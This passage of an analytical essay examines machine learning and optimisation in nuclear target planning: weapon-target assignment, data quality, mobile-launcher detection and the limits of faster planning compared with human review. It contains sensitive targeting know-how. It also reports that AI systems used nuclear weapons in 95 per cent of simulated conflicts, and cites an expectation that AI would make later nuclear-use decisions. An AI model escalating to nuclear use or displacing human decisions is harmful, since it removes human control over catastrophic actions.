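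*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) still describes exact methods as impractical for large real-world problems. The timings from Pytlak and colleagues contradict this for the basic problem, though less clearly for versions with many extra rules. The paper's stronger argument for a heuristic is that no central computer has all the information. Its method is for scattered platforms that each have data on only their own weapons and some of the targets, and that keep radio traffic low to avoid detection. These conditions don't apply to a headquarters planning a nuclear strike in peacetime, which has one list of weapons, one list of targets and no need to limit radio traffic.

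### Learned methods

Machine learning for this step has had support inside the armed forces for some years. Voke (2019), a US Air Force major, wanted faster targeting in conventional air operations. *Artificial Intelligence for Command and Control of Air Power* explains how an air force might build a machine-learning system, using the example of a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) that pairs weapons with targets.

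Much recent research uses **reinforcement learning**, in which a program tries assignments in a simulated battle, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to score better. Training may take a long time, but the trained model can produce an assignment quickly. That speed suits missile defence, where new threats appear, some interceptors miss, and the defender has to choose again within seconds.

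Two recent studies report promising results for machine learning in assigning weapons to targets, at least within their own tests. Na, Ahn and Moon (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Considering Agent Priority for Weapon-Target Assignment*, studied a defence in which each weapon can engage a threat only during a set period. Their model chooses which weapon should act next, then its target. It reduced threats' chance of survival more than any method they compared it with, especially when the constraints were tight, and it also worked on cases unlike those in its training. Oh, Byeon and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Combat Decision-making*, combined reinforcement learning with a network that represents weapons and threats as linked points. They tested the system in simulated naval and ground combat, where it maintained its performance without retraining when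 the number of units changed.

The significance of these results depends on which methods the learned method was compared with. *Optimization of multi platform dynamic weapon target assignment* (2025) reports better results than a genetic algorithm and a greedy rule, neither of which guarantees the best answer. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports outperforming "selected exact and heuristic algorithms", and the selection matters because one exact method can take hours where another takes seconds. Yoon (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Framework for Combinatorial Optimization Problem*, found that learning beat constraint programming, a general exact technique for problems with many rules, by a margin that grew with problem size. Bertsimas and Paskov published their faster exact method in 2025, a year after Yoon's study.

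Pytlak and colleagues also tried exact optimisation on a battle fought in several rounds. Their program solves the assignment problem, fires only the weapons due in the first round, checks which targets remain and solves the problem again. With 400 weapons and 400 targets over three rounds, the first solution took two to three seconds and the later ones less than a second. Checking between rounds roughly halved the value that survived, compared with assigning everything at once. They cite an earlier learning-based approach that needed several hours of computing for at most 60 weapons and 60 targets. This comparison puts the learning-based approach at an unfair disadvantage, because it addressed a broader problem in which the defender also had to decide how many weapons to save for future attacks.

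Their tests assumed that no new targets would appear and that the program knew every probability of destruction. Oh and colleagues call such fixed inputs unrealistic in combat, which is a good reason to train a model in a simulation where sensors miss things and decoys work. The argument is weaker for deliberate nuclear planning, where the list of targets can stay fixed while the computer works and planners can wait for a proof that the answer is the best one. Even in a crisis, fitting one new target into an existing plan may involve only the few weapons that can still reach it, and an exact solver can handle a problem that small almost instantly.

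### Where learning can help

Assignment is therefore mostly a job for optimisation, but machine learning can support it in two ways.

One use of machine learning is to replace a slow damage calculation with a fast estimate. Suppose a detailed simulation takes ten minutes to run and planners want to compare 100,000 combinations of weapon and aimpoint. Running them all on one computer would take almost two years. Planners could instead run 2,000 simulations in two weeks, train a model on the results and use it to estimate the rest, then run the full simulation on the most promising combinations.

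That last check is essential because the model will make errors, particularly for sites unlike those in its training runs. An optimiser selects the combinations with the highest predicted scores, so it tends to pick those that the model has mistakenly scored too high.

The other use is to guide the search. In tests by Pytlak and colleagues with 400 weapons and 400 targets, a better set of starting groups cut the time for one exact method from 25 seconds to less than one. A conventional search heuristic supplied those groups, but a model trained on earlier plans could do the same. A bad suggestion wouldn't make the final answer wrong, since the solver would still have to prove that answer, but it could slow the search considerably. The same starting groups slowed another exact method from about two seconds to ten.

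### The numbers that people must supply

Every method described so far needs the values *V*ⱼ as inputs. Mammadov and colleagues call them priority weights and treat them as given. In the two-target example, if an official lowers the value of B from 9 to 2, the best plan now sends both weapons to A, for an expected value of 9.8. B drops out of the plan even though the weapons and probabilities are the same as before.

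Oh and colleagues consider the value of a destroyed target hard to assess in real combat, so they trained their model to maximise the survival of the defender's own platform instead. That goal is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but in setting it the researchers decided what the weapons were for before training began.

The formula also gives no value to unused weapons. Pytlak and colleagues found that their program kept firing until it ran out of weapons if a target might still be standing, and they suggested adding a penalty for each weapon used. Mammadov and colleagues include such a penalty. In a nuclear plan, whoever sets the penalty helps decide how much of the force stays in reserve.

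The damage levels that US guidance requires can matter as much as target values. If each weapon has a damage expectancy of 0.69 and succeeds or fails independently, a requirement of 0.90 takes two weapons per target and a requirement of 0.95 takes three. For 1,000 targets, raising the requirement from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore takes another 1,000 weapons. Under the U.S. Air Force guide, if the available forces cannot meet an objective, targeting staff are to inform the commander, who can change the objective or accept a lower result.

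A machine-learning model could estimate from old plans how much weight planners had given to different targets. This might expose inconsistencies that nobody had noticed. The estimates would not show that the old weights were right, or that a new president would accept them.

### A war plan on personal computers

Outsiders have shown that much of this work is possible without secret data or specialized computers. Four researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, reconstructed parts of the US nuclear war plan in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001). They used personal computers and commercial mapping software that a university team had helped them adapt. They built databases from declassified documents, arms control declarations, satellite images, maps, census figures and weather records. They also had US government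 data and software on the effects of nuclear weapons.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) modelled two kinds of attack on Russia. An attack on its nuclear forces used about 1,300 warheads, destroyed most of those forces and caused 11 to 17 million civilian casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths. An attack on cities used fewer than 200 warheads and caused more than 50 million casualties. NRDC used the results to argue that the United States, which then had more than 7,000 strategic warheads, should reduce its arsenal.

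The researchers could not compare their work with the real plan, whose targets and assumptions were secret, and they claimed only to approximate certain aspects of it. Still, a small team with ordinary computers had estimated damage and casualties for an attack on a whole country's nuclear forces, and computers have become much faster since. Computing power is unlikely to limit a military command with far better data.

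The casualty estimates by McKinzie and colleagues varied widely, partly because deaths from fallout depended on conditions no planner controls, such as wind speed and direction and whether people had taken shelter. They recalculated the attack for different months and different amounts of shelter. A planner can use software to repeat such calculations thousands of times, but cannot know the weather on the day of an attack when writing the plan months in advance.

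## Does nuclear target data suit machine learning?

According to the bounded-data argument, target planning suits machine learning because a model would have to deal with a small, known and slowly changing set of facts. Airfields, missile silos and command bunkers stay in place for decades, and analysts have usually photographed and catalogued them long before a planner aims anything at them. The weather on the day is one of the few things in a nuclear plan that nobody can look up beforehand.

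The strongest case that nuclear target data suits machine learning begins with the size of the catalogue, which holds thousands of installations rather than every object on a battlefield. A country has only a few types of nuclear weapon, and its engineers have spent years measuring their yield, accuracy and reliability. Developers can use physics models to generate as many worked examples as they want. The format of a target record rarely changes. In peacetime, planners can take days to check an output before anyone relies on it.

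Lin makes the point about time in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, and favours uses where people can compare the output with a known right answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, argues that some highly structured tasks, such as image recognition, fit AI perfectly, while others are too complex. The other claims here are inferences from how planners work. GAO and STRATCOM described the target records and damage models, but they were not discussing machine learning.

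Whether the argument holds depends on the task. A model needs examples to learn from, someone must be able to check its answers, and the world must still resemble the examples when a planner uses the model.

### Records, photographs and paperwork

Machine learning is a good fit for matching duplicate records, though this is an inference from the state of the data, not a reported use. Old databases contain duplicates, as STRATCOM's did in 1994. One entry might list a fuel depot, and another, 300 metres away, might list "petroleum storage" under a different spelling of the town's name. A model could compare names, coordinates and functions and estimate the chance that both entries describe one place. It could learn from the many such cases analysts have already settled. Depots don't move, and a photograph will usually show whether a match is correct.

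The weak point of nuclear target data is errors that the records share. Two databases may agree only because one was copied from the other. If analysts had overestimated the hardness of a type of bunker, a model trained on their records would repeat the mistake for every new bunker of that type. It would still score well in testing, because the test answers would contain the same mistake. Adding more records of the same kind would not expose the mistake. Analysts corrected their Soviet hardness estimates mainly through new tests, models and intelligence.

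Detecting change at a known site is also promising. A model compares this month's photograph of an airfield with last month's and flags a new shelter or a longer runway. The location is already known, each site has its own history of images, and an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Snow, shadows and ordinary building work also change the images, but they recur, so the model can learn to discount them.

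It is harder to work out what a new building is for. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, written partly at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Loss (2019) argued that pictures are a poor guide to a vehicle's role, which is what really distinguishes it from other vehicles. The same applies to a shed with a closed door. Here the model should flag the building for an analyst, who should work out its purpose with help from other intelligence.

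Estimating weapons effects offers the best supply of training examples, since developers can run the damage simulation as often as they need to train a faster model to approximate it. The physics will also be the same when planners use the model. McDonnell and colleagues list better modelling of nuclear effects among China's likely aims for AI in its nuclear forces. But the fast model learns only to match the simulation. If the simulation overstates damage to deep bunkers by 10 per cent, the fast model will too, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. Only measurements from real explosions could do that, and most of those date from the Cold War.

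A fast model can also give misleading results when the question is too narrow. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a planner who tells an AI system to maximise the chance of destroying one target. The plan works, but the explosion throws up dust and fallout that ruin other missions nearby. If a model were trained on single explosions, its data would contain no examples of this.

Drafting is the least contentious task. Lin points out that people in every nuclear command write reports, almost certainly with word processors that suggest the next word, and he calls this use of AI entirely uncontroversial. A language model trained on old plans could go further and draft the standard parts of a plan document. Staff could check the number of sorties or the list of aimpoints against the planning database, but they could not check a paraphrase of the president's guidance that way. If the draft changed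 "avoid" damage to a city to "limit" damage, the sentence would still read well and a database check would not catch the error. The guidance is also the part most likely to have changed since the old plans were written, so the model may reproduce limits that no longer apply.

### Training for a war that has not happened

The best-known objection to machine learning in nuclear forces is that no nuclear war has provided data to train it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote that developers would have to use simulated data to train a model to detect a nuclear attack, which raises the risk of an accident or a hidden flaw. He was writing about early warning, and his objection applies only partly to target planning. Whether two entries describe the same fuel depot doesn't depend on how a war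 would unfold, but whether a bomber can get past the enemy's defences does.

McDonnell and colleagues explain why this gap is hard to close. Crises and wars are rare and seldom resemble one another, so most of the available data comes from peacetime competition. They give the example of a missile whose guidance system was trained on the enemy's peacetime defences and those its developers expect in wartime. If the enemy does something else, the system may not detect the change, and the missile fails. A planner who used a similar model to estimate the chance of arrival would have the same problem on a larger scale, because that estimate is used to calculate the damage expectancy for every target behind those defences.

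Horowitz replied to his own objection in a podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), by pointing out that a person who watches for missile launches has trained on the same simulated data. He would ask of any such system, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" He was also more confident about launch detection than about many other uses, because a launch is a fairly distinct event.

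Software should be compared with real human planners, and the people who estimated Soviet air defences during the Cold War had no data from a nuclear war either. But people can draw on knowledge from outside their training. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system relying on the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data the sensors would produce in one. Recognising the mistake required information from outside the sensor data. Similarly, a planner who sees an odd estimate can telephone the analyst who wrote it.

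Predicting how an enemy would react to a strike is a poor fit for machine learning on every count. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models for this, for example to judge how far a war with China could go before China used nuclear weapons. The Pentagon does need such predictions, but there are few nuclear crises to learn from. Nobody can check most of the predictions either, because each crisis happens once and nobody finds out how the enemy would have responded to an option the president rejected. Leaders also change, and they may act differently because they know somebody is trying to predict them.

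Even an accurate lesson from peacetime can mislead a model in wartime. McDonnell and colleagues describe a model that has learned that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. But in a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy who chose a cyberattack over a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate.

The figures that people cite for and against such systems are weak evidence either way. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that software from Rhombus Power, a US defence contractor, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who predicted every morning in the year to 24 February 2022 that Russia would not launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine that day would have been right 364 times and still missed the invasion.

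The Heritage Foundation also cites a King's College London study, in which AI systems used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts, as a reason not to let computers decide on nuclear use. The study examined how the systems behaved when they played national leaders, not how well they would predict real ones. Still, a planner who asked one of them to play the enemy might greatly overestimate the likelihood of nuclear use. It would be safer to ask the system for reactions that the staff had overlooked and leave people to judge how likely each one is.

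### A hundred launchers among a million objects

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks that can drive to a hiding place, raise the missile and fire it. Analysts may know the base and the type of truck, but during a crisis they need each truck's current location, which the catalogue doesn't contain.

Part of the difficulty is that launchers are rare, so even an accurate detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct alerts. Suppose satellites photograph 1,000,000 vehicles and other objects of about the right size, and 100 of them are launchers. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900 objects will find 99 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

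In general, if launchers make up a share *π* of the objects, and the detector has a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are correct is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

With *π* at one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. A detector that caught every launcher would add one correct alert to the 99. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, would make about half of the alerts correct.

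Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99 per cent of the objects and would find no launchers. Loss describes how training can push a model towards this behaviour. The training data contain few pictures of launchers and a great many of other vehicles, so the model can raise its accuracy by rarely or never identifying a launcher. Developers can add synthetic pictures of launchers to balance the numbers, but the model may then flag ordinary trucks that resemble the synthetic launchers.

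A second check can help a lot if its errors differ from those of the first. The table continues the example, with an object counted only if it passes every check.

| Checks | Launchers still flagged | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two looks with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two looks, where 500 lookalikes fool the detector each time | 98 | 500 | 16% |
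| The same two looks, then a different sensor | 88 | 50 | 64% |

If the errors are independent, as they might be when a passing shadow caused the false alarm, two looks almost solve the problem. But a tanker truck that looks like a launcher will probably still look like one an hour later. In the third row, half of the original false alarms are such lookalikes, and further looks with the same sensor would remove few of them.

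Another kind of sensor might help, because it measures something else, such as heat, radio signals or the shape of the vehicle in radar. The last row assumes such a sensor passes 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the lookalikes. Most alerts are now correct, but the search misses 12 of the 100 launchers, because each extra test can reject a real one. An analyst could miss fewer by accepting alerts on weaker evidence, but would then get more false alarms.

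Both looks also have to be at the same truck. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the next satellite passes overhead half an hour later, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was first seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Roads narrow this down, but the area may contain other trucks. If a drone could survive over enemy territory, it could watch the launcher continuously and would not need to find it again.

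### The search for mobile launchers

American forces faced the lookalike problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks. Loss recounts that the US-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against the launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of them and special forces about 20 more. A later official survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and possibly all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that gave off similar signals.

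Machine learning seemed to offer a better way to analyze the data. *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program to find hidden nuclear missiles*, a June 2018 Reuters report carried by Egypt Independent, disclosed that the US military had several classified programs that used AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers. The Trump administration had proposed $83 million for one of them in the following year's budget, more than triple the previous amount. One pilot project focused on North Korea. Researchers looked for patterns and anomalies in data that included radar images taken through storms and foliage, and the military was already testing an early prototype for tracking launchers. According to budget documents, the work was expected to extend to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups.

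The people involved knew the software could make mistakes. William Roberts, who led AI work at the government's satellite-imagery agency, said many commercial products were good if half right, but his agency had to be right. The agency had used AI to scan 12 million images and had made progress in detecting whether a given object was present. Steven Walker, who ran the Pentagon's main research agency, wanted people to review the results because an opponent could fool such systems. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already caused an advanced Google classifier to label a plastic turtle as a rifle.

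Some officials thought parts of the program could be usable in the early 2020s, but there is little public evidence of how it turned out. The New Republic cites a 2024 trade report that Rhombus Power tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, which is different from finding launchers before they fire. Horowitz, writing in 2026, still describes near-real-time tracking of mobile launchers as something drones and algorithms could make possible.

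Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out a serious case that nuclear target data will suit machine learning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States probably collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in large datasets. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures of them are easy to get, as is information about their weight and speed. A model could be useful without finding a launcher's exact location. If it greatly reduced the area where the launcher might be, an attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover that area.

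Sensors might also cover most of the ground. Loss describes a study in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight well-placed drones could watch about 97 per cent of them continuously. Loss objects that Lieber and Press assumed every launcher in view would be identified. In the example above, each sweep of a million objects produced about 1,000 false alarms. Fifty such sweeps a day would produce about 50,000, although many would be the same trucks flagged repeatedly.

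The other side will adapt. Lalwani and Winter-Levy list countermeasures, several of them cheap: hanging netting over roads, building decoys, driving faster and, in a war, attacking the satellites. In the earlier example, raising a launcher's speed from 40 to 60 kilometres an hour would more than double the area to search, because the area grows with the square of the speed. Parade photographs would be of limited use in finding a launcher under netting in a forest. An enemy who learned how the model worked could design decoys to fool it, or tamper with its training data, a danger that Loss raises, as do McDonnell and colleagues.

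Some of Loss's technical objections are dated because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, but his point about testing still holds. He argued that nobody can fully validate such a system without using it on the real problem, and that doing so would risk nuclear escalation. Analysts could partly test a model in peacetime by having it look for launchers during another country's exercises, and other intelligence might confirm what it found. But they would not have a complete list of where the launchers had been that day, so they could not tell how many the model had missed.

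The 2026 war against Iran tested part of this against conventional missiles. According to media reports cited in CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-supported targeting software, was key to the campaign's fast pace. Yet more than a month into the war, about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to US intelligence assessments described in Ynet's *US intelligence*. Israeli officials put the share still in operation at about 25 per cent, excluding buried launchers. In May, The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* cited a New York Times report that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers. These assessments may have counted different things, and Iran may have recovered some launchers in between.

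Some of Iran's launchers survived partly because their crews hid and moved them. CNN's sources, quoted by KQ2, said that the crews had succeeded in firing and then driving off, which made the launchers difficult to track. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako called eliminating Iran's remaining missiles and launchers "maddeningly difficult". But the war was not a clean test of detection, because a launcher in a deep tunnel can survive even if the attacker knows exactly where it is, and the reports on Maven do not show how much it contributed to the hunt for launchers. The war does show that AI-supported targeting and thousands of air strikes were not enough to eliminate a mobile missile force.

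How thorough a search must be depends on its purpose. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear opponent would need to find practically every weapon at the same time. Finding only 88 of 100 launchers would be a disaster, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Loss warns, however, that leaders who believed they were about to be attacked might settle for "good enough" and strike first to limit the damage.

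Better location data could also change a plan that isn't meant to disarm an adversary. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official speaking in a personal capacity, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that information about a launcher in a forest may be slightly out of date, so the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. If a conventional drone already in the area could find and hit the launcher quickly, planners would not need to reserve a nuclear weapon for it.

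### Lin's conditions, task by task

Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky: mistakes have small consequences; companies are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to borrow; people have time to review the output; they can check it against a clear ground truth; the rest of the system still works if the AI fails; and there is a way to prevent the worst results of an error. He considers a use more sensible the more conditions it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things.

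The ratings below for the six planning tasks are inferences from Lin's definitions, not ratings he gave. They assume peacetime work, except for the last two tasks, which matter most in a crisis.

| Task | Small consequences | Commercial parallel | Time to review | Clear truth | Works without AI | Errors containable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
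| Detecting change at known sites | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating weapons effects | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only the simulation | Yes | Mostly |
| Drafting routine documents | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Finding mobile launchers | No | Partly | Little | Partly | Partly | Not after a strike |
| Predicting an enemy's reaction | No | Partly | Little | No | Yes | Not after a strike |

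The conditions resolve some of the objections to the bounded-data argument. Reviewers who have time and a photograph to compare with will catch many bad records, whatever data the model was trained on. They are less likely to catch an error that the check shares, such as when the same mistaken simulation is used to train a model and to test it. The conditions also do little about the launcher problem, because an opponent who hides a launcher also hides the true location that reviewers would need to check the model's output.

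The hardest condition to judge is the size of the consequences. A wrong coordinate in a database carries through to every later step, even though correcting one looks like clerical work. Suppose a matching tool handled the records of 7,000 targets, one estimate of the number in the US plan in 1991, and got 99.9 per cent of them right. About seven would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. Checking every record by hand would use up much of the labour the tool had saved, so the command would have to choose which targets were important enough to check.

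## What faster planning would and would not change

Checking also limits how soon a plan can be ready. How much that matters depends on the deadline. Deliberate planning takes months, adaptive planning takes hours or days, and a president who receives warning of an attack may have only minutes to respond. People who argue for faster planning often conflate these timescales, although software that helps with one may not help with the others.

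### Months, hours and minutes

Much of the time in deliberate planning is spent on steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and some is spent moving information around. According to the U.S. Army's *All According to Plan*, OPLAN 1003, a conventional plan for war with Iraq, took 16 months to update and execute. A major reason was that staff had to transfer information from a disorganised collection of Office and PDF files into tactical systems. A language model could read such files and fill in the fields, but a common file format might work as well.

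Finishing a nuclear plan early does not bring it into force early, because forces switch to it on a set date. *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (Jackson, 1982), a RAND study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, describes how crews sent new target data to their Minuteman missiles about 14 days before that date. Jackson also saw little urgency in peacetime, since targets change slowly. Faster deliberate planning would mainly save labour and let planners use more recent intelligence.

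Adaptive planning has a deadline. In Jackson's account, leaders first review the options and decide. Planners then choose the targets, sort them by type of weapon, group them into packages that one missile or bomber can cover, and send the orders. Finally, units prepare the weapons. Software could help the staff who draft options for the leaders, and it could greatly shorten the planners' work.

Hardware at the launch site may limit how quickly a missile can be given a new target. To give a Minuteman II missile a target that was not among the eight in its computer, a crew had to enter the silo with a special tape, and a faster planning program at headquarters would not have sped up that step. A Trident submarine could take a new target with almost no delay if the target was in range and on one of the cassettes aboard.

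After a warning of attack, the president would almost certainly choose from prepared options, so most of the time would be spent working out what is happening, consulting advisers and sending the order. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that a US alert requires detections by at least two independent sensor systems. Software calculates where the missiles will land, and officers judge whether the attack is real. Software also composes the coded order once the president has decided. AI might combine the sensor data faster, but the missiles' flight time would still limit how long the president has to decide.

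### The case for speed

CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, contains General Cotton's best-known argument for AI at STRATCOM. He wanted to use "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". If a president asked for something new, Cotton would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He said AI could, for example, shorten the work of handling surveillance and reconnaissance products and tracking the status of his own forces.

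Both examples involve work done before anyone chooses a target, and both would help most in adaptive planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) added that Cotton's goal might be out of reach without AI as data streams multiply. That is a fair point, because each new sensor adds work for the people who review its output by hand. But Cotton gave no example of an option that the discarded data would have changed, so it is hard to know how much the command loses by discarding it.

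Vaddi, the former arms control official, made the case for faster planning in a much worse situation, a general nuclear war. He told ChinaTalk that planners would have to work out which targets were already gone, including some destroyed by strikes on neighbouring targets, and keep their own warheads from interfering with one another, all while a president made decisions by the minute or the hour. People could not keep up by hand, because every strike changes the list of targets and may upset the timing of later strikes.

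Vaddi acknowledged that such detail may not matter with so many weapons in the air, but said American planners have always tried to make such a war "slightly less insane". A planner who knows that a target is gone can leave it out of the next strike, which saves a weapon and may spare people living nearby.

Cotton's goal may be some way off. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote that at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for other planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

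### An old problem

Planners wanted to change targets quickly long before they had machine learning. Jackson's study began in 1978 out of concern that a president might pick an attack option for which some missiles had no data, because the number of options was growing and each land-based missile could store only a few targets.

As in SIOP-62, missions depended on one another, so planners might have to rework a whole group of flights if Soviet air defences improved. Jackson thought such improvements were the most likely cause of urgent changes in peacetime.

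Jackson then went through six situations, from ordinary peacetime to the aftermath of the first strikes in a general war. He expected few serious problems in four of them, because the changes would be modest or could wait, and the planning staff would still be in place. He expected serious problems in general war, because an attack might have destroyed the staff, their computers and their communications.

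So Jackson's remedies were about survival more than speed. He wanted the Joint Chiefs' own staff to be able to select targets if the planning headquarters was gone. They could match targets to weapons using charts drawn up in advance. Bomber crews could plan their own flights from a bare list of targets if their bases had the right maps. Jackson accepted that this would be less efficient than central planning, but it could be done.

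His findings also weaken Vaddi's argument somewhat. Software can track destroyed targets only if somebody reports the damage. Jackson expected reports from bomber crews and messages confirming missile launches, but he doubted that reconnaissance sensors and their data links would last long. A launch message does not show whether the missile hit its target. If planners send one weapon with a damage expectancy of 0.69 to each of 100 targets, about 31 should survive, but no program can identify them without further evidence. Satellites are much better than they were in 1982, but an enemy also has more ways to attack them.

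Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, said at the CSIS event that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a regional war. Jackson expected planners in such a war to have to write options on the spot, because they could prepare few suitable ones in advance. The headquarters would probably be intact, though, and the number of weapons small. Faster planning software looks most useful in this kind of war, but an experienced staff would also have its best chance of managing without it.

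Software that speeds up planning need not use AI. Increment 4 of STRATCOM's planning system, the upgrade meant to shorten crisis planning, relied on "proven technologies", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN)* (2019).

### The work that stays slow

Suppose software speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *k*. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p* and the accelerated part takes *p*/*k*. The job as a whole therefore runs faster by a factor of

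1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If software does 60 per cent of the work 20 times faster, the whole job runs only 2.3 times faster. If it does 90 per cent of the work 20 times faster, the whole job runs 6.9 times faster. The table applies the formula to an invented planning job that used to take ten hours, in which the software speeds up everything except human review and approval.

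| Change | New total time | Overall speed-up | Share of new total spent on review and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the work runs 20 times faster | 4 h 18 min | 2.3 | 93% |
| 60% of the work runs 200 times faster | 4 h 2 min | 2.5 | 99% |
| 60% runs 20 times faster, and review takes half as long | 2 h 18 min | 4.3 | 87% |
| 90% of the work runs 20 times faster | 1 h 27 min | 6.9 | 69% |

Once the software is fast, making it faster saves little time. In the second row, a further tenfold speedup in the software saves 16 minutes, while in the third, halving the review saves two hours. A commander whose superiors want options sooner will therefore try to shorten the review next, even if nobody thinks it was too long.

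Cotton's goal of going from two hours to two minutes could leave people little time to review the options. It is possible only if the steps that the software does not speed up took less than two of the original 120 minutes. Cotton was speaking loosely, and preparing options in advance, when people have time to check them, could save some of the time. But if a new option is ready two minutes after the president asks for it, people have had at most two minutes to examine it.

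The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that review takes as long as before. It can overestimate the total time because, as Jackson pointed out, separate units can prepare their weapons at the same time. But it may underestimate review time, because fast software can produce much more for people to review.

*SCEPTER*, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's main research agency, uses software to search for courses of action at machine speed in simplified models of a battle. A few of the best then go to detailed simulators and human reviewers. This keeps the reviewers' workload manageable, but they do not see what the software discarded. If the simplified model leaves out something they care about, such as fallout over an ally, the software may have discarded the plan they would have chosen.

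The pressure on human review would be greater in a war. Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear specialist who took part in the ChinaTalk interview with Vaddi, insisted that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expected AI to make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. If he is right, human review would decrease as more weapons were used.

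### More time to think, or less

Supporters of faster analysis say it would give leaders more time. Sarah Mineiro, a space specialist who used to work in Congress, told the CSIS event that computers should do the pattern recognition and leave the president "a couple more minutes" to decide. Vaddi made a similar argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the president must give an order within 12 minutes of the first warning or lose the missiles in their silos. Cutting the analysis from five minutes to two would leave ten minutes for discussion instead of seven.

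This works because the attacking missiles fix the deadline, whereas in a slower crisis people largely set it themselves. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) considered how a president might respond after an enemy used nuclear weapons in a regional war. They expected pressure to act within hours or a few days, but no fixed deadline. If the staff can prepare options in an hour instead of a day, the president could spend the other 23 hours thinking, or advisers and allies might come to expect an answer the same afternoon.

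Chambers and colleagues worried about two kinds of miscalculation. A president might order a strike because of a false warning or a poor understanding of the situation, or might fail to order one in time when it would have helped. Faster analysis should reduce the second risk. It reduces the first only if the analysis is right, or if people use the time gained to find out that it is wrong.

Better analysis could also remove some false alarms before they reach a president. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was working in 2024 on machine-learning software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI might also detect a failed sensor, which would have been useful in 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused the US warning system to display a Soviet attack. People recognised the error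 in time, as they had with the training tape a year earlier.

But Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on the political and military context. If faster software leads a command to expect its officers to make that assessment sooner, the officers may have less time to consider the context.

Fast planning can also frighten an opponent. Chambers and colleagues imagine intelligence that North Korea is about to move its nuclear missiles out of their garrison to places where they would be harder to hit. A strike that takes a day to plan would be ready too late to offer the president, but if planning takes ten minutes, the president has to decide quickly whether to strike first. North Korea's leaders can foresee this, so they might scatter their missiles at the first sign of trouble or prepare to fire them before losing them.

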